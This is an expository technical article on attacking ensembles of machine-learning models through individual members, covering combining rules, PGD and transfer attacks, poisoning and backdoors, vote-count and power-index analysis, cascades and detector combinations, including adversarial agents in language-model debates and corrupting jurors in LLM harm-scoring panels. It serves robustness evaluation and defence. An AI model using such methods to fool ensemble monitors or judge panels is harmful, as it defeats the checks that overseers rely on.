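# Attacking an ensemble of models through its weakest member

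## What an ensemble defence is and how a member can be compromised

An ensemble is a set of machine-learning models with a fixed rule that combines their outputs into one decision. People build ensembles mostly for accuracy, since models that err on different inputs can outvote one another's mistakes. An ensemble defence combines several models so that an adversary, someone who deliberately tampers with the system, should not succeed by fooling just one of them. Papers call the combined models members, sub-models or base classifiers. Depending on the arrangement, an attacker who defeats the weakest member may defeat the whole ensemble or gain almost nothing.

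Such systems are in commercial use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a phishing detector made of several models, each analysing a different aspect of an image. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

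### From scores to one decision

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the picture shows a cat, the margin in logits is 2. If the margin is negative, the classifier gives the wrong answer.

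Four rules for combining the scores of an ensemble's members recur in the literature. Averaging logits means adding up the members' logits for each class and picking the class with the highest total. Averaging probabilities does the same after softmax. A majority vote counts only the class each member picked. Random choice draws one member for each input and returns its answer. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang et al., 2020) tested all four on image classifiers, along with a vote over each member's two most probable classes. Averages can also be weighted, as in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), where the members' weights are non-negative and sum to one. A stricter rule, which *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) calls unanimity, rejects any input on which the members disagree. The choice of rule determines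 how many members have to fail before the joint decision fails.

### Attacks on an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the usual definition, given by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the altered input must lie close to the original under some distance measure. The maximum distance allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). One common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, all at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so a large change in one place leaves less of the budget for changes elsewhere.

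Most tests of ensemble defences assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every member's parameters and the combining rule. The phishers above presumably knew neither, but according to NIST, testers assume this knowledge because they want to know how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the reference for all attacks that rely on gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and a random starting point within the budget. The gradient of the loss shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result by moving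 any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. This update is written x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L)). The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process for perhaps a hundred or a thousand steps. Because the loss has many local peaks, attackers usually restart from several random points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD seldom misses a much better attack on a single network.

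Tests have often greatly overestimated the robust accuracy of ensembles, which is the share of test inputs they still classify correctly under attack. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, define robust accuracy as the average, over inputs, of the worst outcome that any allowed perturbation can produce. Nobody can search all allowed perturbations of an image, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly, which gives only an upper bound on the true figure. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found that strong existing attacks, including PGD, substantially overestimated the robustness of recent ensemble defences. Under their own attack, most of those defences had a robust accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02,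 about five steps on the 255 scale. Part of the overestimate came from gradient masking, where a defence gives attacks useless gradients and so looks stronger than it is.

An attacker can sometimes fool an ensemble without using its gradients, because an input built to fool one model often fools others too. This is called transfer, and there are at least two ways to measure it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) measures how many of the inputs that fool model *i* also fool model *j*, as a proportion. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses one minus the target model's accuracy on the adversarial examples. The second measure also counts inputs that never fooled the model they were built against, and mistakes the target would have made anyway, so the two are not interchangeable. The 2016 paper also tested an ensemble of different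 kinds of model trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Of the adversarial samples built against a single logistic regression model, 44.14% fooled the ensemble.

### What the designer hopes for

According to Jonas and Evans, ensemble defences rest on the hope that an adversary will not find an input that succeeds against the combination, even though each model may be vulnerable by itself. They add that this depends on which inputs each member misclassifies. Around any given image, each member misclassifies some of the inputs within the adversary's budget. If these sets of inputs do not overlap, no single input fools two members. Where they do overlap, Jonas and Evans call the members "jointly vulnerable". Many training methods therefore try to separate the sets so that an adversarial example transfers to only a few members, which is how *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes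 the aim. Some methods penalise members whose gradients point the same way, and others train one member on adversarial examples built against another.

There is evidence that combining models can improve robustness. Jonas and Evans used certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. On MNIST they could certify 72.7% of test images for a single robustly trained model, 78.1% for an average of two models and 85.6% for an average of ten. These are small networks on an easy task, and each member had been trained to resist attacks on different digits. On CIFAR-10, Devvrit and colleagues took three models that had each been trained on adversarial examples, and a majority vote among them reached 57.32% robust accuracy, against 54.86% for the best member. This gain is small, and because the accuracy was measured by attack, a stronger attack could lower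 it.

Ensembles that relied on diversity alone have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences of many kinds, several of them ensembles, and circumvented every one, although nearly all had been tested against an attack designed for them. In most cases, a simpler attack with a better-chosen loss succeeded.

Members can also be less diverse than they look. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise a given share of a pool of models. A pool is not an ensemble, since the attacker may send each model a different input, but a low count means that the models' weak regions overlap. On MNIST, the count rose as the pool became more varied in architecture and training. It fell substantially when they trained twenty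 varied classifiers on labels from one shared teacher network, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so testing members one at a time would not have revealed the overlap. The count was also lower for pools of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model than for the corresponding parent pools, so choosing models from several vendors may not make an ensemble diverse.

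### Three ways to compromise a member

The attacks described so far change the input that every member receives. An attacker can also corrupt one member's training data, or take control of a single member's input or output.

An attacker has to fool all the targeted members with the same change to the input, and the members may respond to that change in opposite ways. Suppose two members, A and B, both classify an image correctly with a margin of 1, and brightening one patch by *t* lowers A's margin by 2*t* and raises B's by 2*t*. At *t* = 0.5, A's margin is zero and B's has doubled. Yu and colleagues point to this effect in ensembles trained for diversity, where the members' gradients counteract each other and their average is small or misleading. The conflict doesn't arise if, for example, A depends on the sky and B on the road, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker can then alter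 both areas in full, and neither attack weakens the other. Under an ℓ2 budget, the two attacks would have to share the budget. In this setting, disagreement over the same pixels protects the ensemble more than the number of members does.

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data by inserting or modifying samples. How many members this affects depends on how the defender divided the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash function, a fixed formula that depends only on the sample, to assign each training sample to exactly one of *k* parts. They train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. Inserting or removing a sample then changes only one member. Altering a sample amounts to removing one and inserting another, so it can change two. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and similar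 work can bound the number of votes that each poisoned sample affects, which makes it possible to certify predictions. For at least half of the test images, the prediction provably survived more than 500 inserted images on MNIST and nine on the harder CIFAR-10. Older methods such as bootstrap aggregation draw each member's training set independently from the same collection, so one poisoned sample can end up in several of them.

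A backdoor attack combines poisoning with a change to the input. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in one member's training data and later shows that pattern to the ensemble. Every member receives the trigger, but only the poisoned one has been trained to respond to it. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker controls a model's parameters directly, for example through a supplier. If an ensemble's members are bought separately, an attacker can also compromise a single member this way.

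An attacker can control one member's input or output when members have separate inputs or exchange answers. Some self-driving systems run one perception model on camera images and another on lidar (laser ranging) data, then combine the two outputs, which engineers call decision-level fusion. A printed patch on the road changes the camera's view but not the lidar data. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors through the camera alone and cut the average detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156. Most of their targets merged the two data streams inside one network, so they were not strictly ensembles, but the attacker still controlled only one of the two inputs.

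With language models, the compromised member is often a participant in a debate, where several copies or kinds of model, called agents, propose answers, read each other's reasoning and settle on one. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) placed one adversary among three agents for three rounds to persuade the others of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell for every model tested, least for GPT-4o. *MADBench* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by between 10 and nearly 40 percentage points in 2024 experiments of this kind. The agents are only partly separate, because one agent's answer becomes part of the others' input. Debate reduces their independence even without an attacker. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each revised its answer alone.

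The three differ in how the effort of attacking each member combines. When members share an input, the attacker has to solve one joint problem, and progress against one member can undo progress against another. When the training sets are disjoint, or each member has its own input, each member takes a separate amount of effort to compromise. The attacker can compromise one, move on to the next without losing the first, and only has to choose which members to attack. A debate falls between these cases because the attacker can compromise one agent separately and then use it to influence the others.

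### What "weakest" can mean

The "weakest" member of an ensemble can mean the one that is easiest to fool by itself, the one whose adversarial examples transfer best to the other members, or the one with the most influence on the joint decision. Devvrit and colleagues use a version of the first sense, choosing the member that gives the true class the lowest probability among those that still answer correctly. Liao and colleagues use the second, borrowing the idea from Liebig's law in agriculture, by which the scarcest nutrient limits growth. Yu and colleagues weight members by what they call "ease of attack", but they compute it from how the ensemble's output responds to each member's output, which is closer to influence.

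The member that is easiest to fool need not be the one that most affects the ensemble's output. Almost any small perturbation can fool a member whose logits never differ by more than 0.1, but if the ensemble sums logits and the other members have margins of 5, its error barely affects the result. Under a majority vote, the same member counts as much as any other. Cost can also determine which member is attacked. Cheng and colleagues attacked through the camera, although lidar matters more to the fused result, because a printed patch is cheap and tampering with lidar takes special equipment.

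An ensemble's members can become harder to fool individually while adversarial examples transfer between them more often. This happened in experiments in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) that lowered the members' Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. The members also became more alike, and the increased transfer limited the ensemble's robustness. A defender who hardens whichever member looks weakest in isolation may therefore give the attacker a better model for building transferable attacks.

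## How many members must fail under each combining rule

Before running any attack, an evaluator can check whether control of a single member could change the ensemble's decision on a given input. For each member in turn, the evaluator lets that member's output vary freely, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the decision can change. This requires only the members' outputs, the combining rule and the way the rule breaks ties. If no single member can change the decision, an attack that moves only one member cannot succeed on that input, however strong it is. If some member can, the attacker still has to push that member far enough within the perturbation budget. Passing this test does not prove an ensemble robust, because a change to a shared input also disturbs the other members.

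### Averaged probabilities

Let G be the ensemble's gap, meaning the averaged probability of the true class minus that of one rival class. Let g be the same gap for a single member whose weight in the average is w, where all the weights sum to one. The worst this member can do is give the rival a probability of 1 and the true class 0, which takes its own gap from g to −1. Its contribution to the average then falls from wg to −w, a drop of w(1 + g). Full control of the member therefore flips the decision if

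G < w(1 + g).

With more than two classes, the evaluator repeats the check for each rival class, because the ensemble's decision is wrong if any of them overtakes the true class.

Suppose an ensemble averages three equally weighted members, A, B and C, which give the true class in a two-class problem probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55. Their mean is 0.75, so the ensemble's margin G, the mean for the true class minus the mean for the other class, is 0.50. An attacker who fully controls a member with weight w and margin g can reduce G by w(1 + g), which is 0.60 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.367 for C. Controlling A lowers the mean to 0.45 and controlling B lowers it to 0.483, so either is enough to make the ensemble answer wrongly. C is the easiest of the three to fool, since its probability needs to fall only from 0.55 to just under 0.50, but controlling it lowers the mean only to 0.567, and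 the ensemble still answers correctly.

With equal weights, one member can decide the output if the gaps of all the others sum to less than 1. In an ensemble of ten, the other nine must then have an average gap below 1/9, which in a two-class problem means that they give the true class an average probability of less than about 0.56. An attacker who controls *k* of *n* members succeeds if the remaining gaps sum to less than *k*. If every member is certain of the true class, each gap is 1 and the attacker needs more than half the members, as in a vote. The number that must fail therefore depends on the members' confidence on each input, and a single number for the whole ensemble does not show this variation.

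### Averaged logits

A member's probability gap cannot go below −1, but its logit gap has no floor. If the other members' weighted logit gaps sum to S, the attacker needs the controlled member's gap to fall below −S/w, where w is that member's weight, and some value always does. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of vectors tolerates even one corrupt contributor, because that contributor can cancel the others' share and add any result they want. The proof concerns gradients that several computers send while training one model, but the same algebra applies to logits.

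In real networks, an attacker with a small budget can move a member's logits only by a limited amount, which the evaluator needs to know. With two classes, averaging logits amounts to multiplying the members' odds. The odds of the true class are 9 to 1 for A, 4 to 1 for B and 11 to 9 for C, and their product is 44 to 1. A and B together contribute 36 to 1, so to flip the decision through C alone, the attacker has to push C's true-class probability below 1/37.

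| Member | Clean probability of the true class | Flips averaged probabilities below | Flips averaged logits below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.55 | impossible | 0.027 |

Each member has to move the same distance in logits, 3.78, which is the sum of all three clean gaps. A's target of 0.17 is much higher than C's target of 0.027, but A also starts higher. When the members have equal weights, their clean confidence therefore doesn't affect the comparison. The best target is the member whose logit gap falls fastest as the input changes, which may be neither the least nor the most confident. Large swings in a minority of members do occur, since Yu and colleagues fooled logit-averaging ensembles in which most members still answered correctly.

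### Majority vote

When an attacker moves a member from the true class to a rival, the true class loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, use this to certify ensembles that return the class with the most votes and break ties in favour of the class with the lower index. They define the gap as

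gap = (votes for the true class) − (votes for the rival) − (1 if the rival wins ties, otherwise 0).

When members vote, an attacker must change ⌊gap/2⌋ + 1 of them to flip the decision to a rival class, where gap is the winning class's lead in votes over that rival and the brackets mean rounding down. The evaluator computes this number for every rival class and takes the smallest.

If ten members vote 7 to 3 and the true class wins ties, the gap is 4 and the attacker must flip three members, because flipping two only produces a 5 to 5 tie. If the rival wins ties, the gap is 3 and two members are enough. Papers differ in where they put the tie term. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds one when the leading class wins ties, so every gap is larger by one and the number of members needed is half the gap, rounded up. An evaluator who takes the gap from one paper and the rounding from another will be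 off by one member on some inputs, which matters in a small ensemble because flipping one member can be enough to change the prediction.

A, B and C vote 3 to 0 for the true class, so the attacker must change two of their votes. A member's confidence before its vote changes doesn't affect the count, so C, which was useless to an attacker when probabilities were averaged, is now probably the first target. Researchers disagree about whether voting or averaging is safer overall.

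The formula counts members, but the attacker changes something else, such as pixels or poisoned samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd train each member on a separate set of input features, so a changed feature can affect only one vote, and a certificate for *r* members is also a certificate for *r* features. On CIFAR-10, half of their certificates covered at least 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the best earlier defence. Their bound is exact only if the attacker can change any member's vote by changing one feature. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula for poisoned training labels, where the matching assumption is that one flipped label changes a member's vote. They replace this assumption with the number of flips needed to change each member's vote.

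A defender can instead count the members that must resist the attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a theorem that an ensemble with an odd number *k* of members keeps its verdict if (k + 1)/2 of them hold that verdict for every change within the attacker's budget. The theorem is correct, but its condition is often too strict to be useful. Jonas and Evans certified the members of their MNIST ensembles one at a time and found the method almost useless for majority votes in large ensembles, because more than half the members must each have a certificate for the same image. Certifying members separately also doesn't reveal whether their weak spots overlap.

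The number of members that must fail also depends on what the system does when no class has a majority. Under Jonas and Evans's majority rule, a class needs at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 votes, and the system rejects the input otherwise. Suppose ten members vote 6 to 4 for the true class. If an attacker changes one vote, the split becomes 5 to 5 and the system rejects the input. Changing a second vote gives the wrong class a 6 to 4 majority. Whether a rejection counts as a successful attack depends on what the system is for, and the evaluator should decide this before counting.

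### Run-off votes

Under a simple vote, members that pick a third class don't help the leading class win, but they can in a run-off. The members first vote as usual, and the two classes with the most votes advance to a second round. Every member then votes for whichever of those two classes it gives the higher logit.

Suppose seven members vote 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 2 for fox. The true class is cat, cat wins ties, and every member that voted for dog or fox ranks cat second. Under a simple vote, an attacker who moves one member from cat to dog wins by 3 to 2. Under a run-off, cat survives the same change by winning its 2 to 2 tie with fox and then beating dog by 4 to 3, so the attacker has to move a second member.

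Hammoudeh and Lowd show that an attacker can beat a run-off by getting a rival past the true class in the second round or by keeping the true class out of the top two in the first. To keep it out of the top two, two rivals have to pass it. Moving one vote from the true class to a rival narrows the gap to that rival by two and the gap to every other class by one, so each moved vote helps both rivals. The certificate is the number of vote changes needed for the easier of the two attacks.

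### Median

Some ensembles produce a score instead of a class, for instance when language models grade a text, and take the median of the members' scores, which is the middle value after sorting. If an attacker makes two of five scores enormous, they take the top two places, and the median still comes from a member the attacker doesn't control. With three of the five, the attacker controls the median. An attacker must therefore control more than half the members to move the median of an odd number of scores to any chosen value.

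An estimate's breakdown point is the share of its inputs that can be corrupt before it becomes meaningless. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which is about combining explanations from several models, gives it as 0% for the mean, 5% for a mean that leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values, and 50% for the median. When nobody is attacking, however, the median needs about 57% more models to be as precise as the mean. Strictly, a median of 40 models tolerates at most 19 corrupt ones, not the 20 given in the paper, because with an even number of models the median averages the two middle scores, and 20 corrupt scores at one end would include one of them.

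A median that stays within the range of honest scores can still give the wrong verdict. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five language models' harm scores for medical answers. It incorrectly claims that two unreliable jurors cannot corrupt the verdict because the result equals the median of the other three. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two corrupt jurors answer 1.0, the median of all five is 0.6, while the honest median is 0.2. A system that flags anything above 0.5 would then flag the answer because of the two corrupt jurors. The mean does worse in the cases the median is designed for, since one juror at 0.6 among four near 0.1 nearly doubles the average.

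For a fixed threshold and an odd number of members, the median is above the threshold exactly when most of the scores are, so comparing the median with a threshold is a majority vote and the vote-gap formula applies. If five jurors split 3 to 2, flipping one juror in the majority changes the verdict. Evaluators should also check how the code handles output it cannot parse. In the jury's implementation, a juror's unparseable output would have counted as a score of 0.0 on every dimension, so an attacker who could garble that output could force a low vote. No juror's output failed this way in the reported runs.

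For probability vectors, *CEAR* (2026) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' softmax outputs, so that a minority cannot dominate the result. With two classes, this is the ordinary median, which is 0.80 for A, B and C. An attacker who fully controls A or B can lower it to 0.55, and one who fully controls C cannot lower it at all, so no single member can flip the decision.

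A trimmed mean, which lies between the mean and the median, drops the highest and lowest values for each class and averages the rest. According to *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), the damage that corrupt members can do under this rule grows with their share of the ensemble, with disagreement among the honest members, and as the honest average's margin narrows. Defenders who try to make members disagree so that attacks don't transfer between them therefore weaken this protection.

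### Weighted votes and pivotal members

Weights make the count less intuitive. Suppose three members with weights of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 all vote for the true class, and a wrong answer needs more than half the weight. The attacker must fool the 0.50 member and one of the others, because fooling the 0.50 member alone, or the other two together, gives the wrong answer exactly half the weight. The 0.01 member is therefore as useful to the attacker as the 0.49 member, and if it is easier to fool, the attacker has no reason to attack the 0.49 member. If exactly half the weight were enough, the attacker could succeed by fooling only the 0.50 member.

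A voter is pivotal if switching sides would change the outcome. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose first devised in 1946, measures how often a voter is pivotal. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defined a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which the voter is pivotal, and used it to compare voters in different states under the US Electoral College. Three members can vote in eight ways. The 0.50 member is pivotal in six of these and each of the other two members is pivotal in two, so their indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

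The related Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orderings in which a member tips the result when members are added to the vote one at a time. Here the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes the two indices as comparable but not equivalent, because the Banzhaf index counts swings and the Shapley value counts orderings. In this example, both give the 0.49 and 0.01 members equal power.

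Averaged probabilities fit the same scheme. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) treats each of *m* classifiers as a voter whose weight is the probability it gives the correct class, divided by *m*. The ensemble is right if the weights add up to at least a threshold, here one half. In a two-class problem, an attacker with full control of a member can set its weight to zero. A, B and C have weights of 0.30, 0.267 and 0.183, so A and B are the only pair that reaches the threshold. Adding C to a combination never changes the result, so both its indices are zero, while A and B share the power equally. The flip condition gave the same answer for control of a single member, but the zero indices also mean that C is useless to the attacker as a second or third target.

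Banzhaf noted that his index measures the power a system's rules give a voter, not the voter's chance of deciding a particular election. An attacker always faces a particular election, and when all three weighted members vote correctly, none of them is pivotal, whatever its index. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, whereas ensemble members are mostly right and tend to fail on the same inputs. It can identify members whose power does not match their weight, but the attacker's options depend on the votes on each input.

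In an unweighted vote between two classes, the index cannot separate the members that are right. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, derive its exact value for ensembles that break ties at random. If *n* members vote and *n*₋ of them are wrong, every correct member has the value

β = (C(n, n₋) + 1) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, n₋) is the number of ways to choose *n*₋ members from *n*. In a five-member ensemble it is 0.06 when all five are right and 0.34 when the vote is 3 to 2. A closer vote raises every correct member's value equally, so on a single input the attacker can choose among them on cost alone. Their calculation also measures something slightly different from an attack. It compares ensembles with and without a member, and removing a correct vote narrows the gap by one, whereas turning it narrows the gap by two.

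The exact values are quick to compute. For two classes, the time grows in proportion to the number of members times the number of test inputs, even though the definition sums over every possible sub-ensemble. Averaged over a test set, the values differ between members because members are right on different inputs.

Weighted votes can also carry a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, assume that every member without a certificate for the current input might move its weight to the strongest rival. The decision is safe if the certified weight behind the winning class still exceeds the uncertified weight plus the certified weight behind any rival. With weights of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the defender needs certificates for the 0.50 member and either of the others. The 0.01 member is again as useful as the 0.49 one, since 0.50 plus 0.01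 exceeds 0.49.

How the members' certificates overlap matters as much as how many there are. Mangal and colleagues imagine three equal members, each certified on 50 of 100 inputs, with the certificates arranged so that 75 inputs have exactly two certified members. The vote is then certified on 75 inputs, more than any member alone. If instead all three members were certified on the same 25 inputs, and each were the only one certified on another 25, the vote would be certified on only 25.

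### Cascades, where the first certified member decides

Mangal and colleagues proposed the weighted vote as a replacement for cascades. A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that can certify its own prediction, or the last member's answer if none can. A small change to the input can change which member answers, so that member's certificate does not cover the whole cascade, although designers treated it as if it did. For example, on the original image, the first member may fail to certify its prediction, and the second correctly answers "cat". On an image a short distance away, the first member may certify "dog", and the cascade returns that.

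To fool a cascade, the attacker needs to make one earlier member certify a wrong answer while any members ahead of it certify nothing. Every individual certificate remains valid. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one published cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but its accuracy under this attack was 11.17%, even though its best single member had a valid certificate on 95.54% of images. The loss was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 56.65% at a budget of 2/255 and kept 50.13% under attack, still above its best member's certified 46.43%.

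### Rules in which any member can raise an alarm

Other systems reject an input when any member disagrees, as under the unanimity rule, or when any detector in a set raises an alarm. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted has to fool every member with the same input. The attack is therefore at least as hard as fooling the strongest member, and a member that nobody can fool protects the whole system. The attack can be even harder if the members respond to a change in opposite ways.

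Jonas and Evans prove that if an average of logits or probabilities is robust on an input, a unanimous vote among the same members is robust too. If the average favours the true class over a rival, at least one member does as well, and that member will not vote for the rival. The reverse does not hold, since a unanimous vote can be robust on an input where the average is not. However, a single compromised member can make a system that requires unanimity refuse any input, so an attacker who wants to shut the service down needs to compromise only the weakest member.

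The classic test of such combinations is by He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran three published detectors that were not designed to work together alongside one CIFAR-10 classifier. Two were networks trained to tell adversarial inputs from clean ones. One took the image as input, and the other took the output of the classifier's inner layers. The third used a statistical estimate of where clean images fall in the classifier's final hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it as adversarial.

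He and colleagues attacked with full knowledge of the classifier and all three detectors. They merged these into one network by taking the highest of the three detector scores and adding an "adversarial" class, which the network chose whenever that score was above zero. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong class then had to evade all the detectors. From 100 random test images, they kept those the classifier got right and looked for the smallest change that worked, measured in the ℓ2 norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. The average change was 0.11 for the unprotected classifier and 0.18 with the three detectors. They reported this as a 60% increase and judged the altered images indistinguishable by eye from the originals.

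They also built examples against each detector separately and tried them on the others. Examples built to pass the image-based network passed the statistical detector 96% of the time, and those built against the inner-layer network passed it 92% of the time. Examples built against the statistical detector passed the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. An attacker who has beaten either network therefore gets past the statistical detector with almost no extra work, so adding that detector makes an attack only slightly harder. Examples built against one network passed the other about half the time, 43% in one direction and 51% in the other.

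Combinations designed to work together did not do much better. One defence trains specialist classifiers for subsets of the digits, plus a generalist for all ten, and flags an input when they disagree. An attack by He and colleagues fooled the generalist and every relevant specialist at once on all the MNIST images they tried, with an average change of 2.50, against 1.38 for a single classifier. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if any two outputs differ too much. On MNIST, beating the combination took 23.3% more change than beating the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less change, 0.601 against 0.945.

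A combined check should rarely be easier to pass than its hardest part, so the CIFAR-10 result probably means that the search against colour reduction alone did not find the smallest change. The classifier's gradients do not pass through the rounding step, so the search had to come across images that still fooled the classifier after rounding. These distances are only upper bounds, like robust accuracy measured by attack.

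## Choosing one member in advance

An attacker who knows how many members must fail still has to decide which one to attack. The simplest plan is to rank the members once, before the attack, and build every adversarial input against the top one, relying on transfer to fool the rest. If 14 members all classify an image correctly and take a majority vote, an input built against one of them must also make at least six others misclassify it.

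Choosing one member in advance saves computation. Ranking 14 members on 100 images and then attacking one of them on 5,000 images takes 6,400 single-model attacks, while a joint attack that follows the gradients of all 14 members on the same 5,000 images takes about as much computation as 70,000. The attacker also never has to differentiate through the combining rule, so a rule that masks gradients offers no protection. But the attacker searches only where one member is weak. The best possible joint attack does at least as well, so the accuracy left after a one-member attack often overstates the ensemble's robustness.

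### Two rankings

An attacker can rank members by standalone weakness, attacking each one alone and picking the one with the lowest robust accuracy. The attacker can instead rank them by transfer, which means attacking each member on a small sample of about 100 images, running the altered images through the other members and counting how many of those members fail.

Both rankings come from one matrix, with a row for each attacked member and a column for each member the resulting inputs are tested on. The diagonal shows how weak each member is on its own, and the rest of each row shows how well the attack transfers. *Learning from Peers* (2025) compares ensemble defences with a matrix of this kind. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues score each row by the share of all models, including the attacked one, that its inputs fool. If every attack fools the model it was built on, counting that model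 adds the same amount to every row and the order stays the same. If some attacks fail on their own model, the score depends on standalone weakness as well as transfer.

### Fourteen digit classifiers

Liao and colleagues tried transfer ranking on a defence that trains each member on a differently transformed copy of the same images. They used 14 reversible transformations (eight shifts, three flips and three rotations). Every member is the same small network, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and transforms its input before classifying it. To attack a member, they transformed an MNIST image, ran an ordinary attack on the result and then reversed the transformation to apply the change to the original image. They call the member whose adversarial inputs transfer best the "weakest", by analogy with Liebig's law.

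They ran PGD against each member in turn, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and tested the whole ensemble on the adversarial versions of 5,000 test images. They did the same with a model outside the ensemble that was trained on untransformed images. Without an attack, the majority vote was right on 99.70% of the images. The table gives some of their results.

| Attacked model | Images on which PGD fooled it (of 5,000) | Average rate at which these fooled the other models | Majority-vote accuracy left | Averaged-logit accuracy left |
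|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift top left | 4,974 | 76.84% | 16.74% | 10.54% |
| Rotate 270° | 4,975 | 66.98% | 28.42% | 17.40% |
| Flip both ways | 4,986 | 59.74% | 38.54% | 21.74% |
| Shift bottom right | 4,961 | 47.85% | 53.82% | 40.44% |
| Outside model | 4,971 | 65.88% | 33.24% | 30.62% |

The transfer ranking puts "shift top left" first. The standalone ranking puts "flip both ways" first, by a margin of four images, but attacking that member leaves the majority vote more than twice as accurate as attacking "shift top left" does. Sorting all 15 attacked models by transfer gives the same order as sorting them by the remaining majority-vote accuracy, apart from two pairs of neighbours and a tie. Some of that agreement is built in, because both figures come from the same altered images and a vote fails once enough members do.

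"Shift top left" was the best target under all five combining rules. Attacking it reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 15.38% with averaged probabilities, 11.76% when members voted for their two most likely classes, and 24.08% when one member answered at random. The choice of rule had more effect on the ranking of the other targets. With averaged logits, the member trained on horizontally flipped images was the second-best target, at 13.60%, although attacks on four other members transferred better. A transfer count treats every fooled member alike, as a vote does, but averaged logits also depend on how far each member's scores move. This probably also explains why the outside model ranked third of 15 against the majority vote but thirteenth against averaged logits, since its own scores, which presumably moved the most, were not part of the average.

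Attacking through the outside model also requires little knowledge of the ensemble. An attacker with the training data but none of the members could cut the majority vote's accuracy to 33.24%. Liao and colleagues used the same model to attack members trained on irreversible transformations, such as blurring, compression and added noise. Fourteen of these members voting together kept 50.81% accuracy, and quadrupling the number to 56 did not help, leaving accuracy at 48.92%.

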